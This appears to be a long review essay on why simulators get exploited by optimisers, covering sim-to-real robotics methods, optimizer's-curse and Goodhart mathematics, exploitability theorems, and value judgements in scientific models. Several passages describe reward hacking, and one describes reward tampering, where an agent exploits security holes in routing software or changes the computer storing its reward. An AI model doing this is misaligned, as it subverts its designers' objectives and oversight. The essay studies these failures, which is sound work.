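Engineers can remove one exploit that arises when a legged robot learns to throw with an arm. In most simulators, a motor delivers the requested torque immediately and in proportion to the command. Real motors lag, and their gears add friction and slack. A policy rewarded for throwing distance can therefore score higher by commanding movements that only an ideal motor could make.

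Fey and colleagues at MIT worked with a 60-kilogram four-legged robot that carried a 6.8-kilogram arm. The arm's joints contain harmonic drives, gears with complicated friction and lag, so a motor's current doesn't reliably indicate how much torque reaches the joint. Few commercial robots have sensors that measure this torque directly. The researchers therefore developed the Unsupervised Actuator Net, a small neural network that learns to reproduce the real motors' imperfections in simulation without torque measurements.

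1. **Record.** The researchers drove each joint with square and sine waves of different sizes and frequencies, for about 50 seconds of data per motor. They then sent random torques to all the joints at once for about 5 minutes.
2. **Replay.** They put the simulated arm into a recorded state and applied the recorded torques. With ideal motors, it soon departed from the real arm's path.
3. **Correct.** For each joint, the network receives the last 100 milliseconds of position and velocity errors and outputs an extra torque. Nobody knows the right correction in advance, so reinforcement learning finds it, with a reward for keeping the simulated joints close to the recorded ones over 20-second replays.
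4. **Train.** The corrected simulator then serves as the training ground for the throwing policy.

The network outputs a torque correction δτ that makes ‖f_real(s, τ) − f_sim(s, τ + δτ)‖ small, where f(s, τ) is the next state after torque τ in state s. All the arm's joints share one network, which receives information only about the joint it is correcting. This makes it harder for the network to memorise irrelevant features of the recordings.

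The researchers compared six simulators by training a throwing policy in each and running it on the real arm, bolted to a fixed base. The policy from the unmodified simulator moved erratically and failed to throw the ball. Domain randomization also produced unstable behaviour, with or without a module that estimated the parameters during the throw. Two other methods gave promising throws in simulation that transferred less well. One fitted friction, damping and motor inertia to the recordings, and the other used an older kind of motor network that estimates torque from current. The policy from the new method threw farthest in reality and came closest to its simulated distance.

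Mounted on the full robot, the arm threw a 100-gram ball about 20 metres, slightly farther than in simulation. The network corrected only the arm, while the researchers relied on randomized motor strength and control settings for the legs. They also added a hand-written limit on the arm's total power after finding that hard throws could trigger the manufacturer's protective shutdown.

#### A humanoid that runs and jumps

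*Contact-UAN* (Fey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a walking humanoid, whose feet make the replay harder. In a simulator with soft contacts, the ground pushes back only when the foot sinks slightly into it. If a replay starts with the simulated robot 2 millimetres too high, the supporting force drops by about half, and the network learns to correct for the bad starting position instead of a bad motor model. The researchers therefore trained another network to infer, from the robot's joint and motion sensors, how deep and at what angle the simulated foot should start.

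They collected 6.5 minutes of walking on a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid with 29 joints, and used the corrected simulator to train policies for tasks that were not in the recordings. On hardware, the running policy used 20% less torque than a baseline at similar speeds. When told to run at 3 metres per second, it reached 3.13, while the baseline overheated its motors within a few seconds and shut down. A policy for pulling with a set force reduced the error in that force by 43%. Policies from both simulators jumped successfully when imitating a reference motion. After further training for height alone, the policy from the ordinary simulator failed on landing, but the one from the corrected simulator jumped higher and landed safely, even when someone pushed the robot.

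This is strong evidence that engineers can remove an exploit at its source, and that a small amount of data from one activity can help with others. The experiments used one type of robot, with four or five trials per setting in the running and force tests. The baseline policies also trained with randomized robot parameters, while the new ones did not, so the figures compare two complete remedies and do not isolate the effect of the motor network.

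### Accuracy where policies go

Designers usually train or fit a simulator to predict well on average over recorded data, but an optimiser may spend most of its time in situations that the recordings hardly cover. Aljalbout and colleagues describe earlier work in which models that were accurate near high-scoring behaviour outperformed models with uniform accuracy. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, turn this idea into a game. One player chooses a simulator M̂, and an adversary chooses the policy π whose simulated value is furthest from its value in the real environment M:

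min over M̂, max over π, of | V_π(M) − V_π(M̂) |

A simulator that wins this game may still predict badly where errors don't affect value. Dann and colleagues imagine a robot in a room with a television showing static. Training a model for overall accuracy could waste effort on predicting the static, while the game rewards only accuracy that affects the robot's score.

Searching through every policy for the worst one would be impractical. Dann and colleagues show that the adversary can instead solve an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, in which the reward at each step is the simulator's prediction error. They prove that

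largest value gap ≤ γ × L × (the most error any policy can accumulate)

where γ is the discount factor and L limits how sharply a policy's value can change between nearby states. If even a policy trained to look for errors finds few, then no policy under consideration can have a simulated value far above its real one.

Their algorithm alternates between the policy and the simulator. The error-seeking policy collects data from the real environment. A second network, the critic, learns to distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones, and the algorithm adjusts the simulator to reduce the differences the critic detects. The policy then searches for situations where the critic still detects large differences.

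#### The guarantee and its condition

For the average of the simulators produced along the way, Dann and colleagues prove that the value gap is at most γ × L × κ × (average critic loss + critic error). The critic error reflects the limits of the critic network, and κ measures coverage. If some policy would visit a situation 50 times as often as it appears in the data, κ must be at least 50. If a policy can reach a situation that is absent from the data, there is no guarantee. The error-seeking policy is supposed to add such situations to the data, but the theorem assumes good coverage and does not prove that the policy will achieve it.

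Dann and colleagues also prove that the two sides approach a stable solution of a slightly modified game if both use learning rules whose average regret falls to zero, meaning that in the long run they do about as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight. Neural networks generally lack this guarantee. If no simulator in the chosen family can represent the real dynamics, some error will remain however long the game lasts.

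#### Experiments without a robot

In one set of experiments, the researchers trained models of five simulated tasks on data that deliberately included too few examples of difficult situations, such as foot contacts and joint limits. Their method reduced prediction error in those situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with standard training. On a version of Half Cheetah, the error fell from 0.235 to 0.135. On a pendulum, the error in difficult situations fell by more than half, but the average error over all situations rose from 0.055 to 0.076. The new method had an advantage in this comparison because it could collect more data about the difficult situations, while the standard model had only the original, biased sample.

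A second experiment was fairer because both methods collected a million steps of their own data. The researchers then trained a fresh policy entirely inside each finished simulator. Across four tasks, policies trained in the new simulators came close to the best possible score in the target environment, while those trained in the standard simulators failed in three.

The "real" environment in these tests was itself a physics simulator, usually MuJoCo, so the experiments show that one program can learn to imitate another closely enough for training. On a physical robot, a million steps at Half Cheetah's interval of 0.05 seconds would take about 14 hours. Throughout, the robot would earn rewards for doing whatever its learned simulator predicted least accurately, and that could easily include falling over.

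### Knowing what might be wrong

The first step of Aljalbout and colleagues' recipe is to represent every relevant variable, which assumes that the designers know which variables are relevant. The later steps similarly require them to choose which parameters to fit and what ranges to randomize over. *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics* (Carvalho and Nolfi, 2022) points out that the field had no methods for choosing suitable ranges even for a robot's starting position and sensor noise.

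Methods that learn from real data require less foresight, but people still decide what the data can correct. The transferability predictor compared gaits by distance, height and heading, so it could not distinguish two gaits that matched on all three but put different loads on the motors. The game between simulator and adversary takes the list of state variables as given and checks only for errors that change the score. It would ignore errors about a vase that is not part of the reward, just as it would ignore errors about the static on the television.

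While Fey and colleagues were developing the throwing robot, for example, two links of the real arm failed structurally and a third bent slightly. The motor network could not have prevented this, because it could only adjust torques, and the simulated arm had no breaking point. The researchers reinforced the real arm with aluminium tubing and extra bearings, and left modelling structural strength to future work.

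Defenders of the engineering view can reply that hardware tests are meant to find problems nobody anticipated, and that this test did. The reply is convincing when a failure is quick, visible and affordable. Once the arm broke, the researchers knew what their simulator was missing. If the throws had instead been wearing out the gears over two years, every test would have looked like a success.

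## The view that every incomplete simulator can be exploited

The simulated figure hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues think the underlying problem was a failure of abstraction, in which the designer assumed something false about how the simulated world worked and the optimiser found a behaviour that depended on the mistake. An engineer could have corrected the physics and trained the figure again, but in their view this would miss the problem, which can also occur where there is no simulator to correct.

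Their example is a system that directs real traffic. Its designers might assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes, but a sufficiently clever agent could find one and use it to raise its score. The assumption can be implicit, and most likely the designers never thought about it.

Krakovna and colleagues expect the problem to grow. As tasks become more complex, designers can consider fewer of the details, so they make more false assumptions. A better learning algorithm may also find an intricate solution that a weaker one would have missed, so a previously harmless mistake may start to matter. A sandboxed simulator offers one protection, because an agent inside it cannot reach the computer that stores its reward. An agent acting in the real world might be able to reach that computer and change its reward, which they call reward tampering.

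### Picking a winner from many scores

An optimiser keeps the design with the highest score, which can come from a good design or a lucky error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average, because selection favours overestimates. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that an optimiser can systematically exploit the prediction errors of even a very accurate model, so accuracy on past data does not prevent this bias.

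Suppose a team simulates N walking robots, all of which would cover exactly 1 metre in a real test. The simulator's errors follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation, s, of 10 centimetres. With 3 robots, the winner's expected error is about 0.85s, and with 30 it is about 2s, according to the worked example in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. For larger searches there is a convenient formula from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*:

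winner's expected error ≈ s × (0.2069 × ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴

This gives 3.24s for 1,000 robots and 4.87s for 1,000,000. The winner of the larger search would appear to cover 1.49 metres, but its 49-centimetre lead would be entirely error.

Designs usually differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead is real. Let true quality also follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation q, and let it be independent of the simulator's errors. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(q² + s²), and the real share of the winner's lead is, on average,

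q² / (q² + s²)

The share of the lead that is real equals the squared correlation between score and true quality. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) notes that this share stays the same however many candidates the optimiser compares. If quality and the errors have the same standard deviation, half of the lead is real. The share is 80% if quality's standard deviation is twice that of the errors, and 20% if it is half.

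| Robots simulated | All equally good: simulated distance | All equally good: real distance | q = s: simulated distance | q = s: real distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.32 m | 1.00 m | 1.46 m | 1.23 m |
| 1,000,000 | 1.49 m | 1.00 m | 1.69 m | 1.34 m |

When quality varies, more search widens the gap between simulation and reality, but it also improves the real robot's performance. The pessimistic view depends on a worse outcome than this, which sometimes occurs with real simulators. In Mouret and colleagues' experiment, for example, the gaits that scored best in simulation did much worse on the real robot than many gaits that had scored lower.

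### Rare, enormous errors

Normal errors seldom stray far from their average, but a bug can add a huge amount to a score. Suppose q and s are both 10 centimetres, and 1 robot in 10,000 also triggers a bug that adds 10 metres to its simulated distance. A search of 1,000 robots has about a 10% chance of including one of these, and its winner covers 1.21 metres in reality on average. A search of a million includes about 100 of them, and one of them is sure to win. That winner is the best of about 100 robots instead of the best of a million, so it covers only about 1.18 metres on average, slightly less than the winner of the smaller search.

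*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is named after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. The paper treats a score as true quality plus an independent error, and works out what happens to the candidates scoring above a threshold as the threshold rises without limit. If large errors become rare fast enough, as normally distributed errors do, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of these candidates also grows without limit.

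The result is very different if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. If their tail is also sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the survivors' average quality falls back to that of a candidate picked at random, because an extreme total almost always comes from an extreme error. A very high score is then no longer evidence of quality. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a "strong" form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation makes the true result worse.

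A test may end before the downturn appears. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulated picking the best-scoring candidate from groups of up to 512. As the groups grew, the true quality of the chosen candidate kept rising when errors were normally distributed, but rose and then fell under four clearly heavy-tailed distributions. Under a fifth distribution, whose tail was only slightly heavy, quality was still rising at 512, although the theory predicts a fall in larger groups.

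Physics engines could plausibly have heavy-tailed errors, because an unstable simulation can produce enormous speeds. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, mention a Half Cheetah that learned to cartwheel and beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. Designers can guard against such errors by capping the reward, one of the remedies Kwa and colleagues suggest. If every robot that reached 1.3 metres received full marks, a robot that used a bug to reach 10 metres would score no higher than one that really walked 1.3.

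Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with prior expectations, which lowers high scores. For normal errors, this means multiplying a design's lead over the average by its real share. If the simulator is equally reliable for every design, the correction lowers expectations but leaves the ranking unchanged. Otherwise, it can change which design ranks first. Suppose q is 10 centimetres. A walking gait leads the average by 30 centimetres, with s = 5, and a leaping gait leads it by 50 centimetres, with s = 20. The corrected leads are 24 centimetres for the walker and 10 for the leaper, so the team should build the walker.

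To make this correction, the team has to know how unreliable the simulator is for leaping gaits. Hardware tests can provide an estimate, but Krakovna and colleagues' argument is about errors that nobody knows to look for, and the tests help less with those.

### Simulators that reverse a ranking

A proof published in May 2026 makes no assumption about how errors are distributed. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, compare a simulator with a real environment that has the same states, actions, rewards and discount factor but a different transition model. They call the simulator exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

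V_sim(π) > V_sim(π′) and V_real(π) < V_real(π′)

where V_sim and V_real are a policy's value in simulation and in reality. In other words, the simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order. The definition is broad, since any reversal counts, however small it is and whether or not an optimiser would ever produce either policy.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that on any large enough set of policies, a simulator avoids exploitation in only two cases. Either all the policies have the same value in at least one of the two environments, simulated or real, or the policies rank in the same order in both. An inaccurate simulator can still preserve this ranking. In one of their small examples, each simulated transition has a 30% chance of jumping to a random state, but the ranking of a simple family of policies stays the same.

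"Large enough" means that the set contains some policy together with every sufficiently small adjustment to its action probabilities. The set of all policies that act on the current state is large enough. Engineers cannot avoid the problem by considering only policies that score within a fixed margin of the best, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state, because those sets are also large enough.

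#### How the proof works

The proof is simplest for policies that can flip a weighted coin at the start of an episode and then commit to the result. Suppose the simulator never reverses a ranking. Then one policy is best and another is worst in both simulation and reality, and weighted coin flips between them produce every value in between. Suppose some other policy's value is 60% of the way from worst to best in simulation but only 40% in reality. A fifty-fifty coin flip between the best and worst policies would rank below it in simulation and above it in reality, which is a reversal. The two percentages must therefore match for every policy, so simulation and reality rank all policies identically.

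Most robot policies choose an action from the current state and have no memory of an earlier coin flip. Flipping a new coin at each step produces different behavior from flipping once at the start. In a corridor, a robot that flips once between "always left" and "always right" will reach one of the ends, while a robot that flips at every step will mostly wander around the middle.

For policies without memory, Bhamidipaty and colleagues compare the slope of a policy's value in the simulator with its slope in reality. A policy's action probabilities are like a position on a map, and its value is like the height of the ground there, with one map for the simulator and one for reality. If the simulated ground rises to the north and the real ground rises to the east, a small step north-west goes up in simulation and down in reality. The policies at the two ends of that step form a reversed pair.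 If the slopes point in opposite directions, a small step along either one also gives a reversed pair.

The remaining possibility is that the two slopes point the same way throughout the set. A policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so agreement over a small region extends to all policies. The policies must then have the same ranking in the simulator as in reality, which is the exception the theorem allows.

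### Bad physics and bad rewards

Skalse and colleagues had proved a similar result for faulty rewards four years earlier. They call two reward functions hackable if changing the policy can raise the expected reward under one while lowering it under the other. Suppose a homeowner cares equally about a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen, but the cleaning robot earns points only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot cleans the same rooms every day, no plan can earn more points than another while cleaning fewer rooms.

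This safety disappears when policies can be random. A robot that cleans only the attic every day earns 1 point a day and cleans one room. A robot that cleans all three rooms on 45% of days, and otherwise does nothing, averages 0.9 points and 1.35 rooms a day. The robot that cleans less therefore earns more reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that on any large set of policies, two reward functions that never conflict like this must rank all the policies in the same order, unless one of them gives every policy the same value.

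Their proof relies on visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by its reward, so it is a linear function of the counts. In a fixed environment, each policy has only one set of counts, whatever the reward. Changing the transition model changes the counts themselves, so the linear argument no longer works. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore needed the argument about slopes, which gives the result on rewards as a special case.

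They also show how to turn any exploitation into reward hacking. Suppose sliding beats walking in a faulty simulator, while walking is better in reality. Now imagine a perfect simulator with a new reward. For each action in each state, the new reward equals the slider's visit count minus the walker's, both measured under the correct physics. The slider must come out ahead, because its lead under this reward is

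Σ (slider's visits − walker's visits)²

which is always positive if the two policies behave differently. A bad reward has reproduced the mistake that came from bad physics. The construction matches only one reversed pair at a time and may rank other policies quite differently from the faulty simulator, but it helps explain why the line between reward errors and environment errors is hard to draw.

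The opposite construction can fail. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe a task with two equally likely starting states, each with one correct action worth 1 point. One policy is always correct, another is always wrong, and a third is correct in only one of the states. These policies rank in the same order under every transition model, so no error in the physics could reverse that order, though an error in the reward easily could, for example by giving points for the wrong actions.

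This example also shows that one of the more hopeful results about rewards does not carry over to simulators. Skalse and colleagues showed that for a finite list of policies, except in degenerate cases, there is always an imperfect reward that treats some policies as equal but never reverses a pair. The lack of such a guarantee for simulators is harmless in this example, because every simulator ranks the three policies correctly. A more troubling result for engineers is that Bhamidipaty and colleagues found no simple test for whether a simulator is safe for a given finite list, and they doubt that one exists.

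### The safe horizon

A simulator poses little danger if it reverses the order of two policies whose values differ by only a millionth of a point. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore call a simulator ε-exploitable only if it reverses some pair of policies whose values differ by more than ε in both worlds. They then calculate how far ahead a policy can plan before reversals of this size become possible.

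The calculation starts from the simulation lemma, a standard result that limits the difference between a policy's simulated value and its real one. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. Let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the horizon in steps, and suppose the reward formula is correct and gives between 0 and 1 point per step. The original lemma states that

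|V_sim − V_real| ≤ h(h − 1)δ

With a horizon of 100 steps and δ = 0.01, this allows an error of 99 points, although no policy can earn more than 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the slack to the way the usual proof adds up errors. It allows the simulator to misplace another 1% of the total probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than 100%. In fact only the share that is still correct can go wrong, so the simulated and real futures overlap by at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps. This gives a smaller limit, B:

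|V_sim − V_real| ≤ B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

In the same example, B is about 49.7 points. Some cases reach this limit exactly, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions. For example, a robot might earn 1 point for each step it stays on a ledge, with one gait that never slips and another that has a 1% chance of a fall at every step. If the simulator swaps the two gaits, an optimiser will choose the one that risks a fall, and the real robot will earn about 50 points instead of 100, even though the simulator is never wrong by more than 1% at any single step.

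The step from values to rankings is short. If a simulator reverses a pair of policies by more than ε in both worlds, its errors on the two must add up to more than 2ε. Each error is at most B, so such a reversal is impossible when B is no larger than ε. Solving B = ε for the horizon gives the longest safe one:

H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

For a tolerance of 1 point, the safe horizon is 11 steps when δ = 0.01 and 101 steps when δ = 0.0001, so a simulator has to be a hundred times more accurate for a policy to plan about ten times further ahead. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also give a simpler rule, that any horizon below √(ε/δ) is safe. Christiano and colleagues' robots had a 200-step horizon. At that horizon, with rewards between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 1 point would require δ to be about 1 in 40,000.

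The formula is hard to use with a physics engine because δ doesn't depend on how far a predicted state is from the correct one. If a deterministic engine places a foot a thousandth of a millimetre from where it should be, it has put all its probability on the wrong state. Then δ = 1, and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε steps. The theory covers only finite sets of states, so engineers could group similar positions, but the result would depend on how they drew the groups. The limit that Dann and colleagues proved avoids this problem because it depends on how sharply a policy's value changes between nearby states.

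### The engineers' reply

Engineers can accept the theorem and keep using their simulators. It proves that a reversed pair of policies exists, but the two policies in the proof are only an arbitrarily small step apart, so they may be almost identical and almost equally good. The theorem also does not show that training would reach them. Bhamidipaty and colleagues themselves think small, rare reversals are unlikely to cause meaningful safety problems.

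Skalse and colleagues made the same concession about rewards, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In many reversals, the policy that would do well in reality has a low score, so an optimiser is unlikely to find it. They point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They also cite an experiment in which other researchers trained on imperfect rewards they had written for nine settings, and the optimiser hacked the reward in five.

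The simulation lemma also limits how much an engineer can lose by choosing the policy that scores highest in simulation. That policy scores at least as high there as the policy that is best in reality. Each of the two scores differs from the policy's real value by at most B, so, as Lobel and Parr show, the chosen policy's real value is at most 2B below the best possible. With δ = 0.0001 and a horizon of 101 steps, the loss is at most 2 points out of 101.

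The actual damage can be far below the theoretical limit. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured it for several three-state examples with a horizon of 10 steps. For a simulator with δ = 0.81, the theory allowed reversals of up to 8.79 points, but the largest was 0.66. For a more accurate simulator, with δ = 0.64, the limit was 8.52 and the largest reversal was 4.35. The less accurate simulator was less exploitable, which fits the engineering view that where an error occurs matters more than its size. According to *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026), errors in learned simulators come from gaps in the training data, which developers can detect and fill.

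In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider Skalse and colleagues' standard too strict to be useful and propose one based on the behaviour of an existing policy, the base policy. Under their standard, a reward is a reasonable proxy for the true goal if the two are correlated over the situations the base policy normally encounters. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy that does worse on the true goal than the base policy.

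One of their tests used a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars shared the road with many human drivers. The goal was to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds went with shorter commutes. When reinforcement learning maximised speed alone, that correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues then added a penalty for visiting situations much more or less often than the base policy did, and commutes became shorter than under the base policy. They prove that a suitable penalty guarantees a minimum improvement, and the penalty can be weaker when the original correlation is stronger. The method also worked for pandemic control, blood-glucose control and the training of a language model.

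The errors in these experiments were in the rewards, and the physics stayed the same throughout. A roboticist could apply the idea by keeping new policies close to one that already works on hardware. This would give up some of the benefit of simulation, because training under that constraint is unlikely to find a radically better policy.

### How much optimisation is too much

The pessimists' best response is that the engineers' evidence comes from optimisers of limited strength. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a model in which a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect reward causes a catastrophe, unless its designers put an astronomical amount of information into specifying the reward. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved, under economic assumptions, that optimising a reward that omits some of what people value can do unlimited harm.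 Both results concern the size of the loss, which the theorem on reversed rankings does not determine, but they need stronger assumptions than that theorem does.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also contains a more encouraging result, called Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designers provide, some imperfect reward would let an agent with sufficiently constrained capabilities improve on present performance. The two sides are fairly close on this point. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty constrains an optimiser, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that anyone who optimises a reward must prevent hacking by limiting either the available policies or the optimisation.

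The disagreement is then about whether engineers can tell when they are approaching the limit. Skalse and colleagues describe training runs in which the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept climbing. An engineer who tested the policy before the collapse would have seen only good results. Hardware tests during training would catch such a collapse, as long as they measured the aspect of performance that collapsed.

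The mathematical guarantees are weaker when the simulator leaves something out. The simulation lemma and the safe horizon both assume that the simulator and reality have the same states, so only the predicted transitions can be wrong. In Krakovna and colleagues' traffic example, the simulator would have no variable for a security hole in the routing software. Engineers could compare simulated and real traffic for months and find a very small δ, because nothing unusual would happen on the roads until an agent used the hole.

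## The view that a simulator contains its makers' judgements

In the traffic example, the simulator had no variable for a security hole because nobody had thought to include one. Most omissions, though, are deliberate. A simulator can't include everything, so its makers decide which quantities it contains, how finely it divides space and time, how long it runs and how large an error they will accept. Some philosophers of science argue that these decisions depend partly on what the makers care about. If so, a programmer who picks a simulator settles part of what success means before writing any reward formula.

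Winsberg and Harvard (2024) compare models to subway maps in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*. A subway map shows which lines meet at which stations, because passengers need to know where to change trains. It leaves out the distances between stations and the curves in the track. Passengers could fairly complain about a map that showed two separate stations as one dot, but not about one that colored a line orange when the real line isn't.

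Half Cheetah reflects the same kinds of choice. It doesn't model motor temperature or the load at which a leg would break, and it only approximates contacts. Its 50-second episodes are long enough to compare gaits but far too short for anything to wear out. These choices are reasonable for research on learning to run, but someone who needed a robot to last ten years would want a different simulator.

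### A model of a pandemic

Winsberg and Harvard's main case is CovidSim, a program that a group at Imperial College London used in March 2020 to project the effects of government policies on Covid-19. The group projected infections, hospital admissions, intensive-care occupancy and deaths, but not lost schooling or economic output. The model represented people's ages and whether they worked or studied, but not their income, race or occupation, so nobody could use it to find out whether lockdowns would shift the disease onto people in essential jobs.

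Modellers may leave out a quantity like this because they think it unimportant, or because they expect decision-makers to get the information elsewhere. Winsberg and Harvard favour the first explanation here, because the group's report called suppression of the epidemic "the only viable strategy" while acknowledging that suppression would have profound social and economic effects.

The group faced a similar problem in choosing inputs. It needed to know what share of infected people would die, and had two sources of data. Every passenger on the *Diamond Princess* cruise ship had taken a test, but few were of intermediate age. Hubei province in China had far more cases at every age, but nobody knew how many people had been infected there. The group estimated that number from evacuation flights, on which 6 of 689 people tested positive. One more positive test would have lowered all the estimated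 rates by a seventh. The group used the Hubei data, although the resulting rates implied that 2.9% of infected people on the ship would die, and the actual figure was 1.4%.

Winsberg and Harvard describe such a choice with decision theory. Let U₁ be the value of the outcome if the model overestimates the danger, and U₂ its value if the model underestimates it. Two data sets have probabilities P₁ and P₂ of leading to an overestimate. A modeller should prefer the first when

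P₁U₁ + (1 − P₁)U₂ > P₂U₁ + (1 − P₂)U₂

which simplifies to (P₁ − P₂)(U₁ − U₂) > 0. Someone who considers an underestimate the worse mistake should therefore pick whichever data are more likely to overestimate. The formula ignores how large each error would be, and real modellers have to make hundreds of these choices together. CovidSim had 940 parameters. Winsberg and Harvard think modellers can rarely state all the values and probabilities behind their decisions, a claim they call the inarticulability thesis and connect with earlier work by Wendy Parker and Winsberg.

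If the thesis is right, asking modellers to be open about their values will not help much. A group could announce that it preferred to overestimate deaths, but readers would still not know how many lost years of schooling it would accept to prevent one death. However, the case does not show why the Imperial group preferred the Hubei data, since a larger sample that covers every age is an ordinary scientific reason to do so.

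### Priorities left over from earlier versions

Some of the value judgements in a model may come from people who stopped working on it long ago. Winsberg argued this about climate models, and Parker (2014) sets out the argument in steps in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*.

1. Scientists estimate the probability of a future change in climate from the spread of results across current models.
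2. That spread depends on past choices, such as which physical process the modellers added next and how they represented it.
3. The evidence often did not settle those choices, and social values filled the gap.
4. Nobody can now correct for the effects, because the choices interact and some are decades old.

Today's probabilities therefore partly reflect social values. The order in which processes were added to the model also matters, because what the model already contains may limit the form in which a new process works. As *why values and science* (2016) points out, these are past values, and they affect the results whether or not anyone still holds them.

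Parker accepts that values have some influence but thinks Winsberg exaggerates it. Modellers may instead add a process because they already have the code, because they are experts on it, or because a leading laboratory included it. The influence also shrinks when scientists report their uncertainty in broad ranges. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, calls an outcome "likely" if its probability is at least 66%. The outcome would therefore still be called "likely" if a different history of model-building had moved the estimate from 75% to 80%.

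Convenience probably explains many omissions in robotics too. MuJoCo treats a cup as a filled-in shape by default, which probably doesn't reflect anyone's judgement about cups. But the simplification matters just as much to a user whose robot has to pour tea, and that user still has to decide whether it is acceptable.

### Why testing does not settle the choice

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that no model of a natural system can be verified. Verifying a model means demonstrating that it is true, which is possible only in a closed system such as mathematics, where the symbols have fixed meanings and nothing outside can interfere. Natural systems are open. A groundwater model, for example, requires values for how easily water passes through blocks of rock that may be kilometres across,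 but most measurements come from a much smaller scale. An engineer may be able to prove that a simulator's algorithm is correct, but not that its equations and inputs describe a particular valley.

Agreement with observations only partly supports a model. Different models can produce the same output, just as different combinations of mass and friction can explain the same pushed block's motion. Two errors can also cancel each other, making a faulty model appear correct. A model that fits past data may still fail to predict later events. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that checked groundwater models against later events and found that none had predicted them accurately. When two models fit the data equally well, people have to choose between them on other grounds, such as simplicity, elegance, or personal and political preferences.

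Oreskes and colleagues expected the same limits to apply to many artificial intelligence models. They also admit that their logic applies to every scientific hypothesis, so it alone is no reason to distrust simulators in particular. How hard it is to check a model against reality varies a great deal. One of their main examples is a proposed nuclear waste store, where nobody can wait to see whether the model was right, whereas a roboticist can often find out the same day.

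### Adequacy for a purpose

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that trying to confirm a whole model is usually a mistake, because its makers know from the start that some of its assumptions are false. Parker thinks evaluators should instead ask whether the model is adequate for a purpose. In one version of Parker's definition, a model is adequate for a purpose in a given type of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose.

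A model's adequacy depends on the combination of the system it represents, the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal. A model with very accurate equations can fail to explain anything if its users cannot follow them. A simplification that amplifies errors in the starting data can ruin a forecast, although the same model might work with a better way of estimating those data. A false model can also be adequate for its purpose. Jakobi's simulated corridor had no T-junction, but it could still be used to evolve a controller that worked in a maze with one.

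Climate scientists have applied this standard to a recent generation of models. They excluded some of the models, or gave them less weight, when estimating future warming but not when estimating certain other variables, according to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022).

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that value-laden choices make a model's answers wrong. People's values help determine a model's purpose and how often it may fail before they call it inadequate. Once they have settled both, whether the model meets the standard is a question of fact. For example, a subway map that leaves out distances can still be right about every connection.

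The reply assumes that somebody checks the model against the purpose it is actually used for. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that such checks can fail when different people generate and use the data. Wallis is discussing data sets, but physics engines have a similar division, since their developers cannot foresee every task that users will define. Optimisation also changes how a simulator is used, so one that is adequate for comparing a few engineers' designs may be inadequate for searching through a million.

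### Two transit simulators

In an invented example, a city has 80,000 residents who can drive and 20,000 who cannot, and each wants to make one trip a day. Design A is a fast railway with few stations and large car parks. Design B is a dense network of buses. Two simulators use the same streets and timetables, and both predict every journey perfectly. The first records the average travel time of the trips that people make. The second also counts trips by people who cannot drive, and its makers subtract one minute from the average for every 1,000 of these trips. In both simulators, a lower score is better.

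| | Design A (railway) | Design B (buses) |
|---|---|---|
| Trips by people who can drive | 80,000, averaging 24 minutes | 80,000, averaging 26 minutes |
| Trips by people who cannot drive | 5,000, averaging 41 minutes | 15,000, averaging 45 minutes |
| Score in the first simulator | 25 | 29 |
| Score in the second simulator | 25 − 5 = 20 | 29 − 15 = 14 |

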